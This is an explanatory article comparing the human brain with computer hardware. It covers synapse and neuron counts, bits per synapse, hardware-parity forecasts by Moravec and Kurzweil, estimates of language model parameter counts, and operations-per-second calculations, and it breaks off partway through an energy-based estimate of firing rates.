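# Comparing computer hardware with the human brain: synapse counts, operations per second and the record of speech recognition

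## What is being compared, and in what units

Comparisons between computer hardware and the human brain measure the brain's capacity in units that also apply to a machine. Forecasters have made these comparisons since the 1980s, mostly to judge when computers might be able to do what people do. Some count the connections between nerve cells, some scale up from a small, well-understood piece of tissue, and others estimate how many arithmetic operations per second would match the brain. *Costs of human-level hardware* (2015), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, gives a range from about 30 trillion to 10 trillion trillion operations per second.

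### The crossing-lines argument

The best-known use of such a number is to forecast hardware parity, the point at which a computer has the capacity that a given estimate assigns to the brain. The forecaster plots how much computer capacity a fixed sum of money bought in each past year and extends that line until it reaches the estimate.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made the argument famous. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated the brain's computing power at 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second) by scaling up from the retina. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 150 machines built between 1900 and 1997 and expected $1,000 of hardware to match the brain in the 2020s. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) used data on 49 machines and an estimate of 20 million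 billion calculations per second for the brain, and arrived at about 2023.

The choice of $1,000 matters a good deal. Moravec estimated that the biggest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of the brain's power, but they cost tens of millions of dollars, and he thought nobody would use one to do what any person can do. His date is therefore for when a $1,000 computer matches the brain, and a forecaster who assumed a bigger budget would name an earlier one.

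Quantities this large usually appear in powers of ten. 1e15 means a one followed by fifteen zeros, and 4e15 is four times that. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 1e17 is four orders of magnitude, or ten thousand times, as large as 1e13. The forecasters' graphs have logarithmic scales, on which each equal step up the page multiplies the quantity by the same factor. Steady percentage growth therefore appears as a straight line, which is easy to extend.

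The crossing itself is one line of arithmetic:

years to the crossing = log₁₀(B / C) / g

B is the brain's capacity, C is the capacity the money buys today, and g is the growth of C in orders of magnitude per year. By Moravec's figures, $1,000 bought 1 MIPS in 1990, eight orders of magnitude less than the brain's capacity. Closing that gap takes about 27 doublings. The gap closes around 2017 if capacity doubles every year, as he believed it was doing in the late 1990s, and around 2030 if it doubles every 18 months, the rate he gave for the 1980s.

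The predicted date depends on the logarithm of B, so even a large error in B moves it relatively little. Kurzweil relied on this, writing that errors of orders of magnitude would move his dates by relatively few years. With annual doubling, a tenfold error moves the date by only 3.3 years, but slower growth increases the shift. *Trends in AI*, a set of estimates that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, reports that AI chips' performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. That is 0.17 orders of magnitude a year, so a tenfold error now moves the date by nearly six years.

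Errors of more than tenfold are easy to make. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and arrived at a plausible range of 1e13 to 1e17 operations per second. If hardware performance doubles every year, it would pass the top of that range 13 years after the bottom, or 23 years after at the slower recent rate.

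### Neurons, synapses and spikes

The human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, or nerve cells, a number most authors round to 1e11. A neuron receives signals from other cells through branches called dendrites, and these signals raise or lower the voltage across its membrane. When the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron sends a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, down a long fibre called the axon. The neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes it sends per second, measured in hertz (Hz). Carlsmith (2020), in the summary *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, considers an average of 0.1 to 1 Hz most plausible, so a typical neuron is silent nearly all the time.

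The axon splits into many endings, and most of them meet another neuron at a synapse. A spike arriving there can release chemicals that cross a thin gap and push the receiving neuron's voltage up or down. The expected size of the push is the strength, or weight, of the synapse. Experience changes these weights, and neuroscientists attribute much of the brain's learning and memory to them. Carlsmith estimates that the brain has roughly 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, or one thousand to ten thousand per neuron.

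This textbook picture leaves out other kinds of signaling. Neurons also release chemicals that drift through the surrounding tissue, some pass current directly to each other, and the brain's other cells, the glia, signal too. Nobody yet knows how much of this a computer would have to reproduce. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet Carlsmith reported in 2020 that nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations.

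### Speed on the machine side

The usual measure of a computer's speed in this field is FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second. A computer stores a floating-point number in a form like scientific notation, and an operation is an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two such numbers.

Older forecasts use MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction may add two numbers, fetch one from memory or decide what the program does next, so MIPS do not convert exactly into FLOP/s. Kurzweil's "calculations per second" are even less precisely defined. Carlsmith compares Moravec's figures with FLOP/s estimates without converting them, but this matters little because the estimates differ so widely.

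A chip works faster on numbers that it stores with fewer binary digits, or bits. NVIDIA rates its current Rubin GPU, a chip that does very many calculations in parallel, at 3.3e13 FLOP/s for 64-bit numbers, 4e15 for 16-bit numbers and 5e16 for 4-bit numbers, the last with a shortcut that skips zeros. The highest rating is about 1,500 times the lowest, so a forecaster can get an earlier date for computers matching the brain by using the 4-bit figure. All three ratings are theoretical peaks. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, from Epoch AI, suggests assuming 30% of the rated speed for large language models.

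### Memory and communication

Speed is only one part of capacity. A computer also has to store the information it works on and move it to where the arithmetic happens.

Moravec estimated the brain's memory by allowing one byte (eight bits) for each of 1e14 synapses, which makes 100 million megabytes. That is one megabyte for each MIPS in his estimate of the brain's speed, about the same ratio he found in computers from the 1940s to the 1990s. A machine with that ratio takes about one second to run once through its memory.

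Moravec expected computers to have one byte of memory for each operation per second, but that ratio no longer holds. A Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of memory (2.9e11 bytes) and performs 4e15 FLOP/s at 16 bits, which is less than a ten-thousandth of a byte for each operation per second. Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough for the brain's tasks, given the right software. One Rubin GPU has four times that speed, but it would take about 350 of them to hold as much memory as Moravec estimated for the brain.

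In artificial neural networks, the counterpart of a synapse's strength is the parameter, a number that training adjusts. Each parameter commonly takes up two bytes of memory, and each pass through a typical network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, so memory and computation grow together. Patel and Singh (2026) calculate in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* that GPT-3, a language model from 2020 with 175 billion parameters, needs 350 gigabytes. That is more than one Rubin GPU can hold. Some newer designs need less computation for the same amount of memory because they use only part of the network at a time. Patel and Singh give the example of Mixtral, which holds 46.7 billion parameters in memory but uses 12.9 billion for any one piece of text.

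Communication is often the main limit on a machine's speed. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. A Rubin GPU reads 19.2 terabytes per second and can do about 200 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. A model serving a single user needs only about one operation per byte (two for each two-byte parameter), so the arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time. Serving many users at once helps, because the chip can read the parameters once for all of them, but it must also keep re-reading each conversation's stored context. Patel and Singh conclude that memory, rather than arithmetic, is the decisive limit on these models.

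The dimensions also grow at different rates, which is a problem for an argument that relies on a single growth trend. *AI and Memory Wall* (2024) reports that the peak arithmetic speed of AI hardware rose 60,000-fold in 20 years, while the rate at which chips read from memory rose 100-fold and the rate at which they exchange data with one another rose only 30-fold.

In 2015, AI Impacts priced brain-equivalent hardware separately on each measure and got very different answers. Enough storage cost between $300 and $3,000. Enough communication, measured by how fast a computer can follow links through a large network, cost between $200 million and $7 billion. Enough arithmetic cost between $100,000 and $30 quadrillion. Someone who looked only at storage would have concluded long before 2015 that computers had matched the brain. Carlsmith's FLOP/s figures assume that the machine has all the memory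 and communication it needs to keep its arithmetic units busy, so a chip that reaches 1e15 FLOP/s meets only one of several conditions for matching the brain.

### Running a system and training it

FLOP/s is a rate of computation and FLOP is an amount, related in the same way as speed and distance. The difference matters because a neural network uses computation both while it is being trained (training compute) and when the finished system does its task (running compute).

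Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, a network that sorts photographs into categories. It uses about 1e10 FLOP to classify one picture, and training it took about 1e19, a billion times as much. The calculation behind the larger number comes from OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*. One pass of a picture through the network takes 11.4 billion multiply-and-add pairs, each of which counts as two operations. In training, every pass forward also needs a pass backward, which works out how each parameter should change and costs about twice as much as the forward pass, so the total triples. The training set held 1.2 million pictures, and the network went through all of them 128 times:

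11.4e9 × 2 × 3 × 1.2e6 × 128 ≈ 1e19 FLOP

Without Carlsmith's rounding, the ratio of training to running is closer to half a billion (3 × 1.2 million × 128 ≈ 4.6e8). A computer that sustained 1e15 FLOP/s would finish the training in three hours and could then classify more than 40,000 pictures per second.

Estimates of the brain's capacity concern the compute needed to run a program, not to train it. A crossing date based on them is the date at which $1,000 of hardware could run a brain-sized program if somebody already had one. Moravec and Kurzweil both knew this. Moravec expected factories to train the programs on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own, then copy the result into every robot. Kurzweil described years spent teaching one research computer to recognise speech from thousands of hours of recordings, after which any personal computer could load the trained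 patterns in seconds. Copying spreads the cost of training over many machines, but somebody still has to pay it once, and the crossing-lines graph leaves it out. That cost has risen because training compute has grown much faster than hardware has become cheaper. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train leading language models has risen fivefold a year since 2020, largely because developers use more chips and run them for longer.

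### What counts as a match, and the evidence for it

Carlsmith thinks the question of how many FLOP/s are "equivalent" to the brain is poorly posed, and explains why with an analogy. Suppose someone wants to build a brick bridge across a river, and the only existing bridge is made of steel. No particular number of bricks is equivalent to the steel bridge, but studying it may show that 100,000 bricks would be enough, even though a clever design might need far fewer. Similarly, brain-based estimates can show that some capacity is enough for the tasks people do, but they provide little information about the minimum.

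The estimate also depends on the level of detail being reproduced. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to one of his books, Kurzweil estimated that reproducing the functions of all the brain's regions would take 1e16 calculations per second, and that simulating the important behaviour of every neuron and connection would take 1e19.

Anatomists count neurons and synapses, which gives a rough idea of how much the brain could store. Mechanistic estimates combine those counts with firing rates and a guess at the computation each spike requires. Functional estimates take the computation needed to do the job of one part of the brain, such as the retina, and scale it up to the whole brain, assuming the rest is similar. This avoids the guess about mechanism. Physics sets an upper limit on the brain's computation, because the brain uses a known amount of energy and erasing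 information requires at least a certain amount.

Only records of performance show what machines do as they get faster. Speech recognition is a useful test case because nearly everyone can do it and researchers have measured machines' errors at it for five decades, in some cases against human transcribers. Moravec also cited it in 1998 as a skill that had improved as computers gained speed, so its history can show how much of the improvement came from faster hardware and how much from better algorithms and more data. Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts are also evidence, since the dates they named have now arrived.

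## Counting synapses and the information they store

Anatomists know the number of synapses in the human brain to within a factor of about four, but commonly quoted figures vary more widely, partly because of a multiplication error. The amount of information a synapse holds is even less certain, which makes it hard to compare a brain's synapses with a language model's parameters.

### Counting neurons

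The standard count of neurons comes from a method called the isotropic fractionator. Researchers dissolve brain tissue in detergent until only the cell nuclei remain, shake the liquid to spread the nuclei evenly, and count them in small samples under a microscope. They then stain for a protein called NeuN to find what fraction of the nuclei came from neurons. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, which used the method on eight carnivore species, notes that a few types of neuron lack the protein but are too rare to affect the totals much.

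In 2009, Azevedo and colleagues applied the method to four men's brains and reported an average of 86.1 billion neurons. Until then, the accepted figure had for decades been about 100 billion, according to *The Search for True Numbers of Neurons and Glial Cells* (von Bartheld, Bahney and Herculano-Houzel, 2016). Goriely could find no study behind that older number (*Eighty-six billion and counting*, 2024).

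Goriely also objects to the new one, because four brains are a very small sample. With a standard deviation of 8.1 billion, the 95% confidence interval for the average is

86.1 ± 3.18 × 8.1 / √4 ≈ 73 to 99 billion

The only other study Goriely found used the same method on five women aged 71 to 84 and gave an average of 67.3 billion neurons, with an interval of 61 to 73 billion. Age, sex and brain weight don't clearly account for the difference, and the two laboratories may have prepared the tissue differently. Roberto Lent, whose group produced the lower count, still defends the higher figure. *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (Lent, 2025) answers the criticisms about sample size and method.

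This dispute makes little difference to hardware comparisons. The lowest and highest figures differ by a factor of 1.6, and the best estimates of the number of synapses don't use the total number of neurons.

### Counting synapses

To count synapses, anatomists cut tissue into slices some tens of nanometres thick and examine them with an electron microscope, looking for places where two facing membranes appear dark and thick. They cannot photograph a whole human brain this way, so they sample small blocks, work out the number of synapses per cubic millimetre and multiply by the volume of the region. A large synapse runs through several slices, so they usually count it only in the slice where it ends.

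Pakkenberg and colleagues reported in 2003 that the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, has about 1.5e14 synapses. BioNumbers, a database of biological measurements, quotes the figure from their abstract in its entry *Number of synapses in cortex*. Most estimates for the whole brain are based on this number or a closely related one.

AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* estimates that the neocortex has 1.4e14 synapses, based on 20 billion neurons with 7,000 synapses each. The group found no convincing measurements of synapse density outside the cortex, so it estimated the neocortex's share of all synapses indirectly. The neocortex makes up about 80% of the brain's volume, which suggests multiplying its synapse count by 1.3 to get the whole brain's, but it uses only about 44% of the brain's energy, which suggests multiplying by 2.3.

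1.4e14 × 1.3 ≈ 1.8e14

1.4e14 × 2.3 ≈ 3.2e14

Both shares are rough proxies. The volume figure implies a neocortex of about 1,000 cubic centimetres. Grey matter, which holds the cell bodies and nearly all the synapses, takes up only about half of that, so the rest must be white matter, the long-distance wiring beneath.

Evidence from mice favours the lower multiplier. *Estimation of the number of synapses in the hippocampus and brain-wide* (Santuy, Tomás-Roca and colleagues, 2020) counted glowing protein tags at synapses across the mouse brain and converted the counts to densities using electron microscopy. Densities were highest in the cortex and hippocampus and low in the brainstem and cerebellum. These densities are minimums because the method misses synapses that lack the two tagged proteins, and it may miss more in some regions than in others.

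### A cross-check from pieces of cortex

Newer measurements of small pieces of human cortex provide a separate check. Shapson-Coe, Berger and colleagues (2024), in *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*, mapped a cubic millimetre of temporal cortex that surgeons had removed to reach the source of a patient's epilepsy. It contained about 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses. Glia outnumbered neurons by two to one, so at most about 19,000 of the cells were neurons, which gives an average of roughly 8,000 synapses per neuron. Dividing by all 57,000 cells would give a misleading figure of about 2,600 because it would include the glia.

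Other estimates are higher. *Volume electron microscopy reveals unique laminar synaptic characteristics* (Plaza-Alonso, Cano-Astorga and colleagues, 2025) reports 4.1e8 synapses per cubic millimetre in the entorhinal cortex, a region involved in memory. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* (Pronold, van Meegen and colleagues, 2024) describes a computer simulation that uses a density of 6.6e8, taken from earlier microscopy, throughout the cortex. BioNumbers' *Number of synapses in cerebral cortex* quotes a 2005 estimate by the neurologist David Drachman of about a trillion per cubic centimetre, or 1e9 per cubic millimetre.

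The cortex has roughly 500 cubic centimetres of grey matter, or 5e5 cubic millimetres. Multiplying each density by that volume gives a total for the cortex:

| Source of the density | Synapses per mm³ | Total for the cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Mapped fragment of temporal cortex | 1.5e8 | 7.5e13 |
| Pakkenberg's total, worked backwards | 3e8 | 1.5e14 |
| Entorhinal cortex samples | 4.1e8 | 2.1e14 |
| Density in the cortex simulation | 6.6e8 | 3.3e14 |
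| Drachman's round figure | 1e9 | 5e14 |

The volume is uncertain too. *Of mice and men*, a comparison of mouse and human neurons, gives about 25,700 neurons per cubic millimetre of human temporal cortex. If the whole cortex had that density, its 16 billion neurons would fill 620 cubic centimetres, and every total in the table would rise by about a quarter.

Drachman's density is the easiest to discount. The same passage gives the cortex 1.5e14 synapses, which at a trillion per cubic centimetre would fit into 150 cubic centimetres, less than a third of the cortex's real volume. That density, a billion per cubic millimetre, is about right for a mouse, according to *SynEM, automated synapse detection for connectomics*, so the figure may have come from animal work.

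The remaining densities differ partly because they were measured differently. Plaza-Alonso and colleagues measured only the neuropil, the tangle of fibres between cell bodies and blood vessels, which fills 86% to 96% of the grey matter depending on the layer. The mapped fragment also includes cell bodies, vessels and some white matter, which lower its average density. Preparing tissue for the microscope shrinks it, which raises the measured density by packing the synapses closer together. In Santuy and colleagues' mouse samples, the volume fell by 14%, so an uncorrected density would have been 16% too high. Density also varies somewhat with location. In the entorhinal cortex, the average ranged from 3.5e8 to 4.7e8 between layers.

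These corrections probably don't explain all of the nearly threefold difference between the mapped fragment and the entorhinal samples. Differences in how synapses were detected likely explain much of the rest. In the fragment, which came from a single patient, software had to find synapses across a whole cubic millimetre, and the team's first published count for the same block was 134 million. The entorhinal researchers worked more carefully, identifying synapses one by one in small stacks of images from three people, but they analysed only about 0.00002 cubic millimetres of tissue in total.

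Excluding Drachman's figure, estimates for the cortex range from 7.5e13 to 3.3e14 synapses. Applying AI Impacts' lower multiplier gives about 1e14 to 4e14 for the whole brain, so AI Impacts' range of 1.8e14 to 3.2e14 is reasonable but somewhat too narrow.

### Where "1e14 to 1e15" comes from

Many authors, including Carlsmith, say the brain has 1e14 to 1e15 synapses. AI Impacts traced one appearance of that range to a website that gave no source or explanation. Multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each also gives this range. In 2015, AI Impacts found that Wikipedia had multiplied 100 billion neurons by 7,000 synapses each to get 7e14. The 7,000 is Drachman's average for neurons in the neocortex, but Wikipedia had applied it to the whole brain.

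This error is large because most neurons are not in the cortex. About 69 billion of Azevedo's 86 billion are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement, and nearly all of those are tiny granule cells. In a blog post comparing the brain with machine-learning systems, the AI researcher Beren says each granule cell has about five synapses. The cerebellum also has about 15 million Purkinje cells, which are much larger and have up to 200,000 synapses each.

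69 billion × 5 ≈ 3.5e11

15 million × 200,000 = 3e12

The cerebellum has only about 3.4e12 synapses, around 2% of the cortex's total, even using the highest figure for Purkinje cells. This count leaves out the cerebellum's rarer cell types. If the cerebellum had 7,000 synapses per neuron, it would have 4.8e14, about 140 times as many.

*On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) repeats this mistake. It estimates the disk space needed for a complete list of the brain's synapses, using the same number of synapses per neuron in every region. On that assumption, the cerebellum has more than five times as many synapses as the cortex. The paper combines four possible neuron counts with 1,000, 10,000 or 30,000 synapses per neuron, which gives totals from 1.5e13 to 2.1e15, a factor of nearly 140. The measured densities rule out both ends of this range. A forecaster who uses 1e15 synapses is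 assuming at least twice as many as the tissue samples support, and probably several times as many.

### Bits per synapse

A synapse's strength could in principle take any value, but the information it can store is limited by how reliably the brain can set that value. Bartol and colleagues measured this reliability in *Nanoconnectomic Upper Bound on the Variability of Synaptic Plasticity* (2015), using a three-dimensional reconstruction of tissue from a rat's hippocampus, a region important for memory. Many synapses there sit on spines, small bulbs that stick out from a dendrite, and a bigger spine head generally means a stronger synapse.

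In a few places the same axon made two synapses on the same dendrite, so both had received the same spikes and been exposed to much the same activity in the receiving cell. If learning set strengths with perfect precision, the two synapses should be the same size, so any difference between them measures the error. The volumes of the paired spine heads typically varied by only about 8%.

Across the whole sample the largest spine heads had about 60 times the volume of the smallest. The researchers then worked out how many different sizes fit into that range if an observer must be able to tell neighbouring sizes apart three times out of four. The answer was 26. Each size is then about 17% larger than the one below it, or roughly twice the typical error. Choosing one of 26 equally likely options takes

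log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits

Later studies by overlapping groups of researchers show that this number varies by brain region. Bromer and colleagues (2018) applied the method to the dentate gyrus, another part of the rat hippocampus, and found 2.7 bits per synapse. Half an hour after strong stimulation of a kind that strengthens synapses, the figure was 3.7 bits. Samavat and colleagues (2024) used a different statistical method to reanalyse the region that Bartol's team had studied, and found 24 sizes and between 4.1 and 4.6 bits per synapse.

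If all the synapses in AI Impacts' range held 4.7 bits, the brain would hold 8.5e14 to 1.5e15 bits, or about 105 to 190 terabytes. At 2.7 bits per synapse, it would hold about 60 to 110 terabytes. Moravec allowed one byte per synapse and got 100 terabytes, which now looks like quite a good guess at raw capacity. But the 4.7-bit and 2.7-bit estimates are both extrapolated from a tiny amount of rat tissue, and nobody has done the equivalent measurement across the human brain.

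### Why distinguishable sizes are not stored knowledge

The 4.7 bits measure how finely the brain can set a synapse. They would equal the information stored only if experience set every synapse independently and the brain could read each one back. The evidence for the figure shows that some synapses are not set independently. When two synapses are the same size because they have the same history, the second adds almost no information. Shapson-Coe and colleagues found rare cases in which one axon made as many as 50 synapses on one neuron.

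Reading a synapse also takes time, because an arriving spike often fails to release any neurotransmitter, and when it does release some, the effect varies. Bartol's team calculated that a synapse would have to average its activity over several minutes to reach the precision they observed. A person recognises a face in well under a second, too little time to read a single synapse to 4.7 bits. The brain can instead pool signals from many synapses, but then they together represent only one quantity.

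Memory experiments suggest a far smaller number. The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated in 1986, from how quickly people take in and forget material, that an adult retains about a billion bits, roughly a millionth of the capacity calculated from synapse sizes. The experiments tested material such as text and pictures and largely left out motor skills and what the visual system has learned, so the true gap must be smaller. But it is hard to see how these omissions could account for a factor of a million.

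Artificial networks have the same gap between precision and knowledge, and researchers can measure it in them. A parameter stored in 16 bits can take up to 65,536 values. Allen-Zhu and Li trained language models on made-up facts, whose information content they knew exactly, and found that the models could store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. Cutting the precision to 8 bits made no difference. Morris and colleagues got about 3.6 bits per parameter by training models on random data, which has no patterns to learn, so the models could only memorize it. Li (2026) treats the two results as a range in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*. Picking one founding year out of 500 plausible ones takes about 9 bits, so storing that fact uses the capacity of roughly three to five parameters.

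### How large the models of 2026 are

The developers of the leading models don't publish how many parameters the models have, so comparing parameters with synapses requires an estimate. Li, the chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, bases his on how many obscure facts a model can state correctly. A model can't derive the opening date of a minor museum by reasoning, as it can the answer to a mathematics problem, so it must have stored the date, and storage takes parameters.

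The test has 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity. The easiest are about things like capital cities, and the hardest include questions about the research fields of little-known computer scientists. Li gave the test to 93 models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and found that accuracy rises by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. This relationship can be used to estimate a closed model's size from its score. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 82.6% correctly, which corresponds to about 4.7 trillion parameters. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 80.5%, which corresponds to about 3.5 trillion.

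Five extra points of accuracy double the estimated size. Li's 90% band is a factor of 3.2 in each direction, so GPT-5.5 could have from 1.5 to 15 trillion parameters. Above one trillion parameters, the line is also based on very few models of known size. Models that decline to answer when unsure look smaller than they are. The estimate is 236 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.8 and up to 1.6 trillion for the earlier Opus 4.6, a difference Li attributes to more frequent refusals in the newer model.

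An earlier version of the paper put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. In *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) reran the analysis and found that the code did not match the paper. Li had subtracted a point for each wrong answer, and the code then raised any negative score for a difficulty level to zero, although the paper said it did not. This inflated the scores of small models, which guess a lot, and so made the line relating score to size too steep at the top. About 9% of the questions were also ambiguous or had wrong answers. For instance, some were about researchers who shared a name with another computer scientist. With both problems fixed, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion.

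Sturb and LawrenceC took the drop as a sign that the method is unreliable for closed models. They did not claim that 1.5 trillion was right. Li replied with a list of defensible scoring choices that produced estimates from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5, and conceded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The 4.7 trillion estimate comes from the revised paper, which removes the penalty for wrong answers and drops 89 faulty questions.

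The critics did confirm that models of a given size released in 2026 stored no more obscure facts than models of that size from 2023, although the newer models were much better at reasoning. This finding matters more for the comparison with synapses, because better training seems to improve what a model can do with its parameters without raising the number of facts that fit into them.

### The storage comparison for 1e13 parameters

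A model with 1e13 parameters would be about twice Li's central estimate for GPT-5.5 and still inside the error band. It compares with the brain as follows:

| | Model with 1e13 parameters | Human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable elements | 1e13 | 1.8 to 3.2e14 |
| Capacity from precision | 20 terabytes (16 bits each) | 105 to 190 terabytes (4.7 bits each) |
| Knowledge it can store | 2.5 to 4.5 terabytes (2 to 3.6 bits each) | unknown |

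The brain has 18 to 32 times as many adjustable elements as the model, but only five to nine times the capacity when both are measured by precision. It would be a mistake to compare the brain's 4.7 bits per synapse with the model's 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, because the first figure measures precision and the second measures usable knowledge. That comparison would make the brain appear to store 24 to 75 times as much. A fair comparison would use usable knowledge for both, as in the bottom row, but nobody has that figure for the brain. If Landauer's billion bits were anywhere near right for factual knowledge, a model of this size could hold at least 20,000 times as many facts as a person, which fits the everyday experience that language models can answer far more trivia questions than anyone alive.

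### Whether a parameter is worth a synapse

The analogy has a sound basis because, in both brains and artificial networks, connection strengths far outnumber everything else that learning can change. Beren points out that even if each neuron had five extra adjustable properties, they would be negligible compared with its thousand or more synapses.

Beren also compared parameters with synapses directly, using language. The brain's main language areas take up around 6% of the cortex at most and have perhaps 400 to 700 million neurons. At 1,000 synapses each, that makes 400 to 700 billion synapses. PaLM, one of the largest language models when Beren wrote, had 540 billion parameters, and Beren judged such models to be within about a factor of ten of human ability at language. This would suggest that a parameter contributes roughly as much to language ability as a synapse does.

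The match is weaker than it looks. The tissue counts give around 8,000 synapses per cortical neuron, which raises the total for the language areas to between 3 and 6 trillion. That agrees with Li's estimates for the much more capable models of 2026. PaLM and GPT-5.5 can both match the language areas, depending on which synapse count one picks, so the comparison is a weak test. The analogy also fits vision poorly. The same method gives the visual cortex 3 to 5 trillion synapses, while the best image classifiers of the time had about 100 million parameters. Beren suggests that the brain may solve a harder problem, since it has to interpret moving scenes, or that artificial networks may use their parameters more efficiently.

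When an artificial neural network reuses its parameters heavily, one parameter can do the work of thousands of synapses. For example, an image network can slide a filter of nine parameters across a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, applying the same nine numbers at every position. The brain cannot copy a strength from one synapse to another, so it would need about 450,000 separate connections to do the same job, and it would have to learn or grow each of them. Language models also reuse parameters, applying the same ones to every word in a passage.

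Sparse models such as Mixtral use only some of their parameters for each word. Li found that the total number of parameters predicts these models' knowledge scores better than the number used per word, explaining 67% of the variation compared with 41%. The total is therefore the right figure to compare with synapses as storage. For computing speed, the number of parameters in use matters more, just as the brain's speed depends on how often its neurons fire.

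Other differences make one synapse equivalent to more than one parameter. A parameter in a trained model is a fixed number, while a synapse grows stronger or weaker for fractions of a second after each burst of spikes and also changes slowly through learning, so a faithful model of one might need several numbers. The effect of a synapse can also depend on which of its neighbours on the dendrite are active. Language models partly make up for lacking the fast changes by keeping the current conversation in working memory outside their parameters.

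However, many synapses may store little learned information. Genes and early development lay down much of the brain's wiring, some synapses duplicate others, and a large share serve breathing, balance and other functions that a language model doesn't have. Beren calculates that a person who read without pause for 80 years would read only about 10 billion words, so the brain has around 20,000 synapses for each of those words. Language models don't use all their parameters to store facts either, since they also need them for grammar and reasoning.

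Beren estimates that the whole brain is equivalent to 10 to 30 trillion parameters. This is lower than AI Impacts' estimate of 180 to 320 trillion synapses mostly because Beren assumes only 1,000 synapses per cortical neuron. A model with 10 trillion parameters has already reached the brain's size by the low end of Beren's estimate, but is more than ten times too small by AI Impacts' count. The number of parameters equivalent to one synapse is also uncertain, and could change this comparison by at least another factor of ten in either direction.

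## Estimating operations per second from synapses and firing rates

To turn a count of synapses into a speed, forecasters multiply it by two more numbers:

operations per second = synapses × average spikes per second × operations per spike arriving at a synapse

The firing rate gives the number of spikes that reach each synapse per second. The last term is the arithmetic a computer would need to reproduce one spike's effect on the receiving neuron. This is the simplest kind of mechanistic estimate. Carlsmith lists nine authors who made one between 1989 and 2017, with results from about 1e12 to 1e17 operations per second. All used the same basic approach, so the number of authors adds little evidence that the approach is right.

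### Three versions of the calculation

One of the nine is the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Carlsmith reports that in 1998 Bostrom assumed 1e11 neurons with 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second at each synapse and 5 bits of information per signal. Multiplying these gives 2.5e17, which Bostrom rounded to 1e17. Kurzweil's 1999 estimate assumed 1e14 connections, each making 200 calculations per second. Carlsmith used a much lower firing rate and counted one operation per spike.

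| | Synapses | Spikes per second | Operations per spike | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 1998 | 5e14 | 100 | 5 (bits) | 2.5e17 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 1e14 | 200 | 1 | 2e16 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | 1e14 to 1e15 | 0.1 to 1 | 1 | 1e13 to 1e15 |

The estimates differ mostly because they assume different firing rates. The middle of Carlsmith's range on a logarithmic scale is 1e14, which corresponds to about 3e14 synapses and 0.3 spikes per second. Bostrom's product is 2,500 times as large. His synapse count accounts for a factor of 1.6, his five bits for a factor of 5, and his firing rate for a factor of more than 300. Kurzweil's result is 200 times the middle of Carlsmith's range, even though he assumed fewer synapses.

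The units also differ. Bostrom counted each bit as an operation. Another of the nine authors, Robert Freitas, assumed that a computer handles 64 bits at a time, so he divided his total by 64. Dividing Bostrom's figure by 64 would reduce it to about 4e15.

Tissue measurements, some from as late as 2025, narrow the synapse count to between 1e14 and 4e14. Multiplying this by Carlsmith's firing rates, with one operation per spike, gives 1e13 to 4e14 operations per second.

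Higher figures are still in use. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) uses 1e16 FLOP/s per human brain, with a range of 1e15 to 1e17, to convert the machine computation a civilisation's energy supply could support into a number of brains. Even with 4e14 synapses and one spike per second, a brain would need 25 operations for each spike arriving at a synapse to reach 1e16. Whether 25 is too many depends on what else a computer has to reproduce besides the spike's arrival.

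### The energy argument for low firing rates

Rates of 100 or 200 Hz are plausible for a neuron that is firing hard, and some neurons in slices of human cortex have fired more than 300 times per second. But the formula requires an average over all neurons and all times of day, and recordings from living brains mostly show rates between 0.01 and 10 Hz.

The average firing rates from those recordings are probably too high. An experimenter lowers an electrode into the tissue and looks for spikes, so neurons that rarely fire are easy to miss. Carlsmith cites one estimate that more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex may be nearly silent.

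In 2003 the neuroscientist Peter Lennie avoided this problem by working from the brain's energy supply. After each spike, a neuron has to pump ions back across its membrane, and the spike also triggers costly events at thousands of synapses. Lennie put the total cost at 2.4 billion molecules of ATP, the chemical that cells use as fuel. He estimated that the cortex uses 3.4e21 molecules of ATP per minute, about 13% of it on spikes. That is enough for

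3.4e21 / 60 × 0.13 / 2.4e9 ≈ 3e9 spikes per second

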